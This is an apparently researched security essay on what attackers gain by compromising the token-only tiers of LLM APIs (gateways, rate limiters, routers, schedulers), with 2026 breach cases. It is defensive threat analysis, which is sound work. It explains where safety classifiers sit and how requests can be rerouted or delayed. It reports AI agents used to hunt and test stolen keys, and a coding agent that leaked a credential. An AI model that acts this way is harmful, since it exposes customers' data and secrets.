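# What attackers gain by compromising the parts of a language model API that handle only tokens

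## The request path and the parts of it that never hold weights

A language model API is a service that lets a customer's software send text to a language model over the internet and get text back. The model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model independently, so developers of closed models guard them closely. Within the service, only the inference workers, the machines that compute the answers, ever load the weights, and customers do not connect to these machines directly.

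A chain of more ordinary programs between the customer and the workers checks who is calling, counts usage, assembles the prompt and picks a worker. These programs handle tokens (the units of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes), the text itself, or only records about it. A token-only tier is a component that handles requests, answers or their metadata but never loads the weights. The customer's prompt, key and answer all pass through this chain somewhere, so an attacker who takes over a component may get some of these without stealing the model. How much the attacker gets depends heavily on the component.

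### One request from start to finish

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an online checkout. The agent is software that lets a model search files, edit code and run commands in a loop. ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, a newsletter article that draws on conversations with OpenAI engineers, follows such a request through OpenAI's systems. Yu and Nathan (2026) give an insider account of much the same stages in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*. Other developers may arrange the stages differently, but they would find it hard to avoid doing the same work.

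The agent puts its instructions, tool definitions and the programmer's task into a request and sends it over an encrypted connection. The connection ends at the gateway, which decrypts the request, checks the customer's key and passes the request on. OpenAI's engineers describe the gateway's work and the next several steps as one API layer, which runs on ordinary processors. This layer holds the whole request in memory and checks that it is well formed and that the chosen model supports every feature it uses. The layer then checks the caller's permissions, and a rate limiter counts each account's requests or tokens and refuses any above a quota.

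The model's input contains more than the customer sent. According to OpenAI's documentation on prompt caching, the assembled prompt begins with a hidden message from OpenAI, followed by the tool definitions, the application developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Instructions that the developer or the application's operator places before the user's text are called the system prompt. The API layer renders all of this into the model's input format and converts it to token IDs, the numbers that represent tokens.

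The main safety checks start at this point. The API layer sends the tokens off for inference and simultaneously runs classifiers over the prompt to detect requests such as those for help with cyberattacks or bioweapons. The classifiers are meant to finish before the first word of the answer comes back. According to ByteByteGo, the API layer streams the answer immediately for some models and cuts it off if a check fails, while for more sensitive models it holds the answer until the checks pass. In both cases the worker begins computing regardless of the result, and the API layer withholds the answer, so the safety check also depends on a tier that never touches the weights.

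Meanwhile, a router chooses which model version, server pool or upstream account receives the request. OpenAI's router picks a machine based on how busy each one is and whether one still has a prefix cache for the conversation. A prefix cache holds intermediate results for the opening part of a prompt, so a machine that has one can skip most of the work. A batch scheduler then decides when the request runs and which other requests the worker processes alongside it. The worker reads the prompt in one parallel pass and generates the answer token by token. In OpenAI's fleet, different machines handle these two phases.

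The first answer in the checkout example is a tool call, structured output that specifies an action for the client's software to take, in this case searching the code. Its tokens go back to the API layer, which turns them into text and streams the text to the agent. The agent runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation again. A heavy task can repeat this loop more than a hundred times.

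OpenAI recently changed that last step for speed, but the change also affects security. Previously, every request carried the full conversation. Now the agent keeps a connection open and sends only what is new, while the API layer keeps the rest in memory. Yu and Nathan write that this includes the previous response, all prior inputs and outputs, the tool definitions and the prompt already rendered as tokens. They report that early users saw agentic work speed up by as much as 40%. An intruder in that layer would find stored conversations, where before there were only requests in transit. The model would also get its conversation history from the server's copy, and the customer would no longer send a fresh copy to overwrite it.

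### What each component needs, and what it gets

The table lists the components in the order a request reaches them. Public documentation describes how data flows in much more detail than how secrets are handled, so the entries on credentials are partly inferred from what each component has to reach. The last row covers the inference worker, for contrast.

| Component | What it reads | What it can change | Credentials it holds | Full text or metadata? |
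|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, run by the developer | The decrypted request and answer, the customer's key, the network address | Any field in either direction; whether the request proceeds | The private key behind the encrypted connection; means of checking customers' keys; access to internal services | Needs the key, headers and model name; gets the full text because it decrypts |
| Third-party gateway, run by the customer or a reseller | The same, for every provider behind it | The same, plus which provider and which paid account serve the request | The keys it issues to users and the provider keys it spends from | Needs the text only to relay it; gets all of it |
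| Rate limiter | Account label, model name, counts | Whether a request passes; how much quota remains | Access to the store of counters | Metadata |
| Prompt assembly and tokenizer | System prompt, tool definitions, the whole conversation, the returned tokens | Everything the model reads and everything the customer gets back | Access to the inference service and to stored conversations | Full text |
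| Safety checks | Prompt text and images | The verdict | None documented | Full text |
| Router, choosing the model version | The model name in the request | Which version or pool answers | Its routing rules | One field, but often receives the whole request |
| Router, choosing the server | Load, cache state, often the prompt or its tokens | Which server answers; in some stacks, the order of the queue | Read access to the cluster's list of servers | Metadata is enough for plain load balancing; cache-aware routing usually draws on content |
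| Batch scheduler | Token IDs, lengths, memory use | When a request runs and in whose company | A local channel to the workers | Mostly counts and cache identifiers |
| Inference worker | Token IDs | The computation itself | The weights | Tokens |

The rate limiter's row is the most clear-cut. Many serving stacks route traffic through Envoy, an open-source proxy. According to Envoy's *Rate limit service (RLS) (proto)*, the message an Envoy proxy sends to its limiter contains a domain, a set of key-value labels and a number to add to the count, with no field meant for a prompt. In Envoy AI Gateway's *Usage-based Rate Limiting*, the gateway reads the model's name from the request and the token count from the response, and passes only those to the limiter. An attacker who controls only the limiter therefore learns which customer used which model and how much, which is commercially interesting,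 but does not see anyone's prompt.

Such an attacker can still tamper with quotas. In the same design, an authorization server can supply each customer's limit with the request, and a limit of zero suspends the customer. If the server supplies no limit, a fixed default applies. The token counts may also be unreliable because, according to Envoy's *AI token usage (proto)*, they come from the model provider and Envoy does not verify them.

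Routers often receive more of a request than they need. Kubernetes, the standard software for running programs across a cluster of machines, has an add-on for model serving called the Gateway API Inference Extension. It needs only the model's name to choose a pool of servers. But customers put that name in the body of the request, along with the prompt, so a helper program has to open the body, which exposes the prompt to it, and copy the name into a header. Google Cloud's *Configure Body-Based Routing* describes a managed version in which the load balancer forwards the request to an extension that does the copying.

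The same is true one step later. In llm-d, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes, a proxy terminates the encrypted connection, holds each request and calls a separate program, the endpoint picker, which returns the address of the best server. The proxy passes the endpoint picker the request's headers and body, according to llm-d's *Endpoint Picker (EPP)*, and the supported configuration also streams the response body to it.

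The picker reads the prompt to find a server that already has its opening in memory, in what is called the prefix cache. It cuts the prompt into blocks, hashes them (reduces each to a short fingerprint) and compares the fingerprints with those of the blocks each server probably holds. llm-d's *Request Handler* offers a parser that passes content through without interpreting it, but an operator who chooses it loses cache-aware routing. By contrast, Red Hat's version of llm-d places a tokenizer inside the scheduler's deployment unit to track what each server has cached (Red Hat, 2026).

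The router from the vLLM project, which develops a widely used open-source inference engine, can send every request with the same session or user ID to the same server, so that the server can reuse its cache without the router looking at the text. The router can also pick servers at random. In both cases it still forwards the text between clients and workers, so an attacker who compromises it can read that text even though the routing decision doesn't depend on it.

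NVIDIA Dynamo, another serving framework, comes closer to having a scheduler that handles only numbers. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, its frontend formats and tokenizes the prompt before routing and converts the answer back to text at the end. The router then scores each worker by adding two counts, roughly the blocks of prompt the worker would have to process afresh and the blocks it would have to keep active while generating. In an example from NVIDIA's *Router Design*, a prompt takes up ten blocks. Three workers have two, five and eight of those blocks cached, and generation loads of ten, five and nine blocks. Their scores are 18, 10 and 11, so the router picks the second worker, which has the lowest.

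The number of cached blocks comes from looking up the prompt's own tokens. In deployments with several routers, an optional setting makes them send one another notices of new requests that include the token sequence, so a router can hold the prompts of customers whose traffic it never carried. Anyone with the tokenizer can turn the token IDs back into text. Some requests also carry the original text beside the IDs, as in an example in llm-d's interface documentation.

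The batch scheduler usually runs very close to the weights. vLLM splits its engine into an API server, an engine core that schedules requests and manages cache memory, and one worker process per GPU, which runs the model. A typical machine with four GPUs therefore runs six processes. The engine core counts as token-only because it does not run the model, but only a process boundary on the same machine separates it from the weights. "Controlling the scheduler" may mean controlling this process or a queue several network hops away, and the two are very different footholds.

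### Why the gateway holds plaintext

Encryption protects a customer's connection against anyone tapping the network, but only as far as the gateway, where the encrypted connection ends. The gateway has to decrypt the traffic because it could not otherwise check a key inside the request, read the model's name, count tokens in the answer or replace one credential with another. It can therefore read both requests and answers, though customers sometimes take the padlock on a connection to mean that nobody between them and the model can.

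*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this for third-party gateways, which many customers place between their own software and the developers' APIs. The paper, like several other studies, calls these gateways "routers". The customer's software connects with a key that the gateway issued. The gateway picks an account with a model provider from a pool, attaches that account's key, opens a second encrypted connection and forwards the request. The answer returns the same way, and the gateway records the usage. Between the two connections, prompts, answers, tool calls and any passwords in them are all unencrypted. The customer's agent cannot tell whether it received the provider's exact answer or a substitute.

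Most of the gateway's work doesn't require access to the text. Xie and colleagues built a gateway that confines the text to a hardware-isolated enclave and leaves authentication, account selection and billing on an ordinary host, where they still work. The two sides exchange eighteen control fields, none of which can carry any of the text, and the host also receives token counts, status and timing. Plaintext is unavoidable at the point in the gateway where the connection ends, but most of the software around that point has access to it only for convenience.

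Third-party gateways are common. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) count over 240 million downloads of the container image for LiteLLM, the leading open-source gateway, and note that OpenRouter, a hosted service, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers. Download counts overstate installations because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly, but a lot of traffic undoubtedly goes through these gateways. Attackers briefly compromised LiteLLM in March 2026.

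What an attacker gains depends on whether they compromise a third-party gateway or the developer's own stack. A third-party gateway does nearly every job in one program and often holds keys to several providers. However, it carries only its own users' traffic, never receives the hidden instructions that the developer adds further in, and can reach the workers only through the public API. The developer's stack divides the jobs among more components, so an attacker who compromises one may get very little. But the stack serves every customer, holds the prompt in its final form, and shares an internal network with more important machines. A request can also pass through both, in which case the customer depends on two gateways but chose only one of them.

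### Five powers

Control of a token-only tier can give an attacker five powers, in varying combinations.

*Reading* means seeing prompts, answers and attached secrets, or, in a component like the rate limiter, only the pattern of who uses what. *Changing* means altering what the model receives or altering the answer before the customer gets it. An attacker can do this from any component that assembles or relays the text, but not from one that receives a copy and returns only a decision, unless the surrounding software also accepts edits from it.

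Routers, and anyone who can edit their rules, can *choose the destination* of a request. Operators need this ability for everyday work. For example, *Inference Model Rewrite* in the Gateway API Inference Extension lets an administrator point a model name at a different version, or send 90% of requests to one version and 10% to another, while the customer keeps using the same name. The feature works within one pool, and a request fails if it lands on a server that lacks the chosen model. An attacker inside a developer's stack can therefore reroute requests only to models that some worker has already loaded. A third-party gateway has more options because it can send a request to any provider where it has an account.

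*Spending* means using computing time at somebody else's expense, through stolen keys, altered quotas or false counts. *Delaying* means holding requests back, reordering them or dropping them. The optional queueing system in llm-d's *Flow Control* sorts requests by customer and priority, reads the customer's identity from a header, and always serves the highest priority first. The documentation warns operators to strip such headers from outside traffic and let a trusted gateway set them. An attacker in that gateway can therefore move one customer to the front and leave another waiting without breaking the scheduler. Small delays add up in agentic work, where ByteByteGo estimates that one extra second per model call adds about half a minute to a long task.

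Only the gateway reliably gives an attacker all five capabilities. The rate limiter allows spending, delaying and limited reading. A picker that routes only on load allows choosing among servers and delaying, and one that routes by cache usually allows reading too. An attacker can't copy the weights from any of these components, because none of them holds the weights.

### A service for the arithmetic

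Some of these powers are easier to judge with numbers. A hypothetical service handles 10 million requests a day, or about 116 per second on average. Requests average 4,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, so the service takes in 40 billion tokens a day and produces 8 billion.

English text runs to very roughly four bytes per token, so a full day of prompts and answers comes to about 192 gigabytes before compression, which would fit on one laptop drive. Spread evenly over the day, that is about 2.2 megabytes per second, which a good home internet connection can carry. The rate limiter's records for the same day total only 2 gigabytes, assuming 200 bytes per record.

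The amount of distinct text would be even lower if many of the customers run agents. By the twentieth tool call in a conversation, an agent on the older kind of connection resends the original prompt, nineteen calls and nineteen results to add one new result. Much of the 192 gigabytes would then be repeated copies of the same conversations, each slightly longer than the last.

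## Reading prompts, outputs and logs

A day's traffic may fit on a laptop drive, but it contains far more than chat. Each request from the coding agent in the checkout example includes the programmer's description of the bug, the operator's system prompt, the source files the agent has opened and the output of every command it has run, which might be an error log or a few hundred rows of real orders. An office assistant instead sends retrieved documents, which are passages the application found in the company's files and added to the prompt. Some prompts also contain passwords and access keys that people pasted in or that agents picked up by opening a configuration file.

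Most of this text comes from the customer. In the hypothetical service, five-sixths of what an eavesdropper collects is input to the model. Customers usually send the material they are asking about, so even a one-line question about a contract tends to come with the contract.

Each request also arrives with an account, a network address and a time, and hiding the text doesn't remove them. Xie and colleagues, whose gateway hides the text in an enclave, list what is still visible from the host machine: the length of the request and the answer, the pace at which the answer streams back, cancelled and retried requests, the account, the provider and the token usage. Their design doesn't pad messages or disguise their timing. From such records alone, an attacker could probably work out when a company's engineers start work and which week it moved a product to a new model.

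### Whether hidden reasoning passes through

Many models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. The developers of closed models mostly keep it from customers, partly because rivals could train on it. How much of the reasoning reaches a gateway depends on the API. According to OpenAI's 2025 documentation, its API returned at most a readable summary. Customers who did not want OpenAI to store the conversation could also request an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which their software kept and sent back with the next request. Anthropic and Google documented similar arrangements for their newer models, with both a readable summary and an encrypted record. DeepSeek's API returned the reasoning as plain text.

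A third-party gateway in front of a closed model therefore gets a summary of the model's reasoning and perhaps a block of ciphertext, while one in front of DeepSeek's API got the full reasoning.

In the developer's own stack, however, a worker produces reasoning as ordinary tokens, so some later component has to summarise and encrypt them. The public documentation does not identify that component. If it is the API layer, which already turns tokens into text, an intruder there could read reasoning that no paying customer can see. This is an inference from the order of the steps, but such access would be one of the larger differences between the two positions.

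### An hour of traffic and a month of logs

An attacker who copies a log store gets earlier conversations, including those of customers who left weeks ago, while an intruder on the live path gets only what passes during the intrusion. Suppose the hypothetical service keeps full text for thirty days, which OpenAI has long documented as the usual limit for its abuse-monitoring logs, and one customer sends 2,000 requests a day of the average length, 4,800 tokens. At four bytes a token, that customer produces 2,000 × 4,800 × 4 bytes, or about 38 megabytes a day, which is one five-thousandth of the total.

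| | One hour of live traffic | One day of live traffic | Thirty days of logs | Time to copy the logs at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole service | 8 GB | 192 GB | 5.8 TB | About 13 hours |
| One customer | 1.6 MB | 38 MB | 1.2 GB | About 9 seconds |

A month of logs holds 720 times as much data as an hour of live traffic. An attacker who wants only one company's logs from that month can get them in seconds.

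A real service would also spread its traffic over many gateway machines. If there were fifty, an attacker on one of them would collect about 3.8 gigabytes a day and, on average, 40 of the customer's 2,000 requests. That would be poor coverage of a translation service, but many agents resend the whole conversation with every call. A single request from late in a session can therefore contain nearly all of it, and an attacker who intercepts traffic for an hour can read messages sent well before that hour.

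Bulk collection is easier to notice than collection from a single customer. The service's answers come to 32 gigabytes of text a day, and sending a copy of everything to an outside machine would add six times that to the normal outbound traffic. The true ratio would be lower, because streaming wraps each fragment of an answer in labels and text compresses well. Still, a developer that watches its outbound traffic has a fair chance of spotting the copy. The single customer's 38 megabytes average about 440 bytes a second, which no alarm based on volume will catch. Interception on the live path also produces no query to record, whereas a log store can record who queried it, and an account that suddenly reads one customer's whole month stands out if anybody checks.

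### Bait in two million prompts

Defenders can also plant credentials in prompts and wait for a thief to use them. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that researchers at the security company Dragos tested this from July to November 2026 by sending nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and a set of credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. When somebody used a key, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from.

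*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers stole data from three companies that host models. The earliest breach dates to mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred of the planted Amazon keys, and tried some of the keys within hours.

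The finding that prompts leaked is solid, because it is hard to explain how else a stranger could log in with a key that existed only in a prompt. The count of three is a minimum, since a thief who read the prompts but never used the keys would not be detected. The method cannot show where inside a provider the leak was. Complete capture during short windows would fit either someone tapping live traffic or someone copying a log that went back only a few hours.

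The study's clearest case of reading from a token-only position involved no break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes an online marketplace for inference where each request goes to the reseller with the lowest price. Dragos found that resellers can see and store whatever customers send just by switching on logging. It traced some of these resellers, who were trying one by one to log in to its test servers and appeared to be private individuals on home broadband. In effect, they ran third-party gateways, and they needed neither the weights nor a security flaw because they received customers' requests in the ordinary course of business.

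### Exposures on record

Most of the other published cases involve applications or stored copies. In one, which involved no attacker, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history on 20 March 2023. OpenAI traced this to a bug in an open-source library that connected its servers to Redis, a fast temporary store in which ChatGPT cached user information. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the next request on the same connection could receive the data left over from it. The bug may also have exposed the first message of a new conversation, and some payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI took the service offline the same day.

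An application was also at fault in the much larger leak from Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that passes its users' messages to other companies' models. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that the app's makers had misconfigured Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, which let an independent researcher reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The database held complete chat histories with timestamps and the model each user had chosen. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) gives the app more than 50 million users, so the leak may have covered about half of them. How long the database had been open is not public. Better gateway security at the companies whose models the app used, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would not have prevented the leak.

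In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek log database open to the internet with no password. It contained more than a million entries, including chat histories and secret keys in plain text. The entries went back to 6 January and Wiz published its finding on 29 January, so the database held about three weeks of records. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch.

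In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found an open store at 302.ai, which *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes as an aggregator, or third-party gateway. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, and notes that nobody has confirmed malicious access. The total size is a poor measure of how much conversation leaked, because chat logs make up less than 1% of the files. The files average about 1.3 megabytes, which would be over 300,000 tokens each as plain text, so most of the volume is presumably images and other media.

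Copies can also end up outside the serving stack. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) reports a leak of some prompts that customers sent to its inference service in June and July 2026. The company had collected samples for software testing and kept them in a private repository. According to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), one of the company's AI coding agents then put a credential for that repository into public code. An intruder downloaded the samples and did not need access to the live service. The samples came mainly from four days between 24 June and 14 July and included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. Together AI disclosed the leak on 21 November, two days after Dragos published its study.

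On 24 October 2026 an intruder breached an outside cloud provider that hosts machines for Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. Fireworks notified customers on 9 November. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who estimated the loss at tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the breach exposed some Notion AI chats. It is unclear whether the files were logs, test samples or something else, so the loss can't be attributed to a particular component.

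NEAR AI's account of its own breach, published on 9 November, is more specific (NEAR AI, 2026). An intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the software that runs its models, and gained control of an inference server, which is beyond the token-only tiers. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as that server processed them, including requests in a confidential mode. The intruder also reached other systems from the server and took account details for about 100 users and the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents. This stored history went back much further than the live requests.

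None of these companies has described an intruder reading live traffic inside a model developer's own gateway. Such intrusions may be rare, but the lack of reports is weak evidence that they don't happen, because the three providers in the Dragos study had not noticed their own breaches.

### What zero retention changes

Many providers offer zero data retention, under which they do not routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request. This would cut the hypothetical customer's 1.2 gigabytes of history to roughly nothing, so a leak like DeepSeek's would expose much less. It does not help against an intruder on the live path, because the gateway still has to decrypt every request. In two of the three breaches that Dragos found, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero retention.

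The promise also binds only the company that makes it, but a request sent through an aggregator may pass through several companies, each of which can read the whole request. Some providers appear not to keep the promise. Dragos sent prompts containing links to one Chinese AI lab's models and observed the lab's systems fetching the links in more than half of them, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection.

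A security scanner might fetch links for good reasons. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, gave that kind of explanation on 24 November for its own handling of some forwarded requests. According to the summary of its notice in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, the company's security monitoring had extracted links from the requests, including zero-retention ones, stored them in security logs and opened some of them. MiniMax has since deleted the stored links and disabled the mechanism on the paths it has confirmed. It found no sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties. Still, many private links let anyone who has them open the document, so a log containing only links can be worth stealing.

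OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports no breach of the company's own systems. OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's offering of one model). Some of these removals were precautionary. The zero-retention setting tells OpenRouter to route a customer's requests only to endpoints with that status, so some customers who chose it had presumably been sending their prompts to endpoints that OpenRouter no longer trusts to discard them.

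## Stolen keys, free use of the model and routes into the wider cloud

Stolen keys are worth more to an attacker who wants money than 192 gigabytes of other people's prompts, because anyone who holds a key can use a model immediately and leave the owner with the bill. Gateways collect keys in normal operation, and attackers went after those keys in the best-documented attacks of 2026.

### What a gateway holds

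A third-party gateway such as LiteLLM has an administrator key, which LiteLLM calls the master key, that controls both the users' keys (often called virtual keys) and the provider keys. The gateway also needs the password to the database where it stores these records. If the gateway runs in a cloud, its machine usually has a role, which is an identity with permissions in the cloud account. Programs on the machine can request temporary credentials for that role.

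| Secret | What a thief gains | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual key | Model use as one user or team | A spending limit; the operator can cancel one key without disturbing anyone else |
| Provider key | Model use directly at the provider, outside the gateway's limits and logs | The provider's own quota and budget for that key |
| Administrator key | Power to create keys and change limits and routes | Keeping the administration pages off the internet |
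| Database password | The stored keys of every user and provider | Narrow database permissions |
| Cloud role | Whatever the machine may do in the cloud account | Narrow role permissions |

Attackers took most of these in a breach that Microsoft (2026) reconstructed. They ran commands inside a company's LiteLLM gateway, probably through known flaws in a version exposed to the internet. They read the running program's settings, which contained provider keys, the master key and the database password. The database ran on a separate cloud service, but the password let them log in and copy the records of models and virtual keys.

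Suppose a company has ten teams that use models from four providers. If every team manages its own keys, a breach of one team's server exposes four keys. With a gateway, each team has one virtual key that an administrator can cap and cancel, so the same breach does much less damage. But a breach of the gateway exposes the provider keys all ten teams depend on and all ten virtual keys, and it lets the attacker see everybody's traffic. The company then has to replace all the keys at once. A gateway can still be worthwhile for a company that guards it well, and Microsoft advises companies to treat gateways as one of their most sensitive stores of secrets.

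Replacing keys also fails if the server that uses them is still compromised. In another breach that Microsoft describes, attackers modified RAGFlow, a document-search application, to send them every provider key users entered from then on. Anyone who replaced their keys before cleaning that server would have exposed the new ones too.

A model developer's gateway holds no upstream provider keys to steal. It may store customers' keys only as fingerprints, but customers send the real keys with their requests, so an intruder can collect them from live traffic. In the hypothetical service, an intruder with access to every gateway machine for a day would have the keys of all customers active that day.

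### Using the model at someone else's expense

Thieves test keys quickly. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), hrbrmstr, a researcher who runs decoy servers, describes planting fake Amazon cloud credentials in files that looked like ordinary configuration. Over six days, one operator stole 53 of them and tried each one within ten seconds of stealing it on Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs models for cloud customers. The operator called the cheapest model available, presumably because a test needs nothing better. These credentials came from decoy files, not a gateway, but a thief who steals the keys held in a gateway could test them just as fast.

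A thief with a working key can use the model, sell access to it or collect answers in bulk to train an imitation. How much this costs the owner depends heavily on the quota. If the hypothetical service charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, an average request costs 1.6 cents, and the customer who sends 2,000 requests a day pays $32. If that customer chose a quota of 100 requests a minute to cover its busiest minute, a thief who uses all of it around the clock can send 144,000 requests a day. Those requests cost $2,304, or 72 times the usual bill.

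An attacker who also controls the rate limiter can raise the quota. A tenfold increase would bring the loss to about $23,000 a day, if the service had the spare capacity. Controlling the limiter alone doesn't give an outsider free use, because the gateway still checks the key and the service still charges the key's owner. It is more useful to someone with a legitimate account on a free or fixed-price plan, where only the quota restricts use.

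The attacker can also use this control to make the API refuse a customer's requests, by inflating the customer's usage count or cutting their limit to zero. No model has to run for this, whereas a thief who has only the key would have to send enough real traffic to fill the quota. The refusals look like the result of the customer's own heavy use.

An intruder who deletes usage records from a third-party gateway cannot hide the spending, because the provider keeps its own count and sends its own bill, which the intruder cannot alter from the gateway. The operator would see the charges but might not be able to tell which virtual key was used. Inside a developer's own stack, the customer's bill may depend on the records that the intruder changed. The developer could compare those records with the load on its inference workers, but a small discrepancy would be much harder to detect than a large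 one.

None of the 2026 attacks described here involved tampering with quotas or bills, but LiteLLM's incident reports show what accidental failures in these records look like. For six days in July, two versions of the gateway rearranged some requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a way that defeated the prefix cache. Among customers who reported the problem, the share of requests that hit the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. The answers stayed correct, so the only symptoms were the cache figures and the bill. An intruder who added a similar amount to a busy customer's usage could plausibly go unnoticed for as long.

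In January, an error in a price list left some users without cost tracking for newer models for about twenty minutes, while the models kept working. In March, LiteLLM reported a bug that put too much into the records. With certain custom safety checks, the gateway could write request headers, including keys in plain text, into its spending logs. Anyone with administrator access, including an attacker, could read those logs. A billing store should contain only metadata, and whoever secures it has to check that it does.

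### LiteLLM in 2026

Attackers reached LiteLLM's users through the software they installed and through gateways the users had left open. The first large incident began on 24 March, when two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public source of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used while building its releases. The attacker seems to have used stolen credentials to upload the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process.

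The malicious code searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a web address that did not belong to the project. According to an alert from NHS Digital, the technology arm of England's health service, the code ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, so users could lose their secrets without running the gateway. Customers who used the official container image, a ready-made package of the gateway, were not affected because that image specified exact versions of its components.

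LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes, while the NHS alert gives almost three hours, from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed the software before 16:00, and a company checking its machines should use that longer window.

In August, the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reported that the March attack reached more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, the automated processes that build and test programs. The figures are best treated as rough, because this entry in the OECD's incident monitor is an AI-generated summary. They are also a poor measure of losses, since a pipeline that holds the keys to a company's whole cloud account counts the same as one that holds nothing of value.

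Even without a malicious release, many operators had made theft easier by leaving their gateways poorly secured. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 9.6%, or about 295, either accepted the default master key or required no login. Those with no login treated every visitor as an administrator. The scan covered only public gateways, so the rate among all installations is probably lower. But Shriki also reports that LiteLLM is present in about a third of the cloud environments in Wiz's data, so even a low rate would mean many open gateways.

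The Wiz researchers then found two ways to get from such a gateway into the cloud around it. LiteLLM lets administrators add their own safety checks as code, and the researchers could use this feature to run code with full control of the machine. Another feature forwards requests to any address an administrator chooses. The researchers could point it at the internal cloud service that issues the machine's role credentials and obtain those credentials without running any code. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in the first feature but left the second unchanged, because the feature is meant to forward requests and using it this way requires administrator access. That reasoning is fair for a well-run gateway, but anybody could get administrator access on the roughly 295 open ones.

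The researchers also found that LiteLLM's entry point for external tools accepted invalid credentials, and they confirmed this on hundreds of public gateways. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers already trying to exploit this flaw on decoy gateways, along with a second flaw that let them run commands.

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, with isolated build environments and signed container images, but the second malicious release still came out of that process on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to a mistake in May, when somebody published a configuration file containing the master key for an experimental tool that runs coding agents. Staff noticed quickly and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, 136 days after the file appeared, an attacker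 used the key to enter the tool and found an access token belonging to an owner of the project's account on GitHub, where the project keeps its code.

The attacker used the owner's token to take tokens from two engineers, disable the restrictions on the release repository and point it at malicious code. The attacker then started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. Approval normally requires a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier the same week. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used an owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

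The project's own system therefore built, signed and published the malware. The signature was valid because it showed that the release came from LiteLLM's pipeline, and it did. The infected release was on PyPI for under two hours and the container images were up for nearly three. Customers who had been safe in March because they used the public images were exposed this time, but those on the private enterprise release were not.

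*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the malware copied provider keys from the gateway's database and requested the credentials of the machine's cloud role. The Microsoft and Wiz accounts describe the same two targets. The attacker had also looked mainly for model provider keys on LiteLLM's internal systems.

After the October release, LiteLLM announced that it would send fixes for its most severe flaws to organisations privately before publishing them, since attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a public fix into a working attack. This should help organisations that receive the early fixes and install them promptly, but it does not protect a gateway that still has its default key.

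In November, Amazon reported that attackers were using AI agents to find such gateways. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. The agents searched the internet for LiteLLM and similar programs, took the provider keys, tested them and put the working ones in a shared pool. They graded a lead as level 1, a key that made a successful call as level 2, and a find with a measurable payoff, such as a balance to spend, as level 3. They rated keys that had been public for more than thirty days as low-value, although the key that gave access to LiteLLM's own systems had been public for far longer.

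According to Digital Matters, the attackers also ran the agents on models billed to the stolen keys. Each working key could therefore be used to find more, so free model use is valuable even to an attacker who has no buyer for it.

Amazon learned all this from decoy servers that posed as model APIs from 3 October to 5 November. The attackers' agents used these servers to get model answers, and so sent Amazon their instructions, tool-call history and notes on hundreds of targets. This is unusually direct evidence of what the attackers wanted and how they worked. It is weaker evidence of how much they got because, as Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out, it comes from decoys and not from investigations at the victims.

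### When "token-only" is true

The software on a "token-only" component handles only tokens, but an attacker who controls the component can use every credential and network connection on the machine. If any of these leads to a machine or store that holds weights, the label understates what the attacker can reach.

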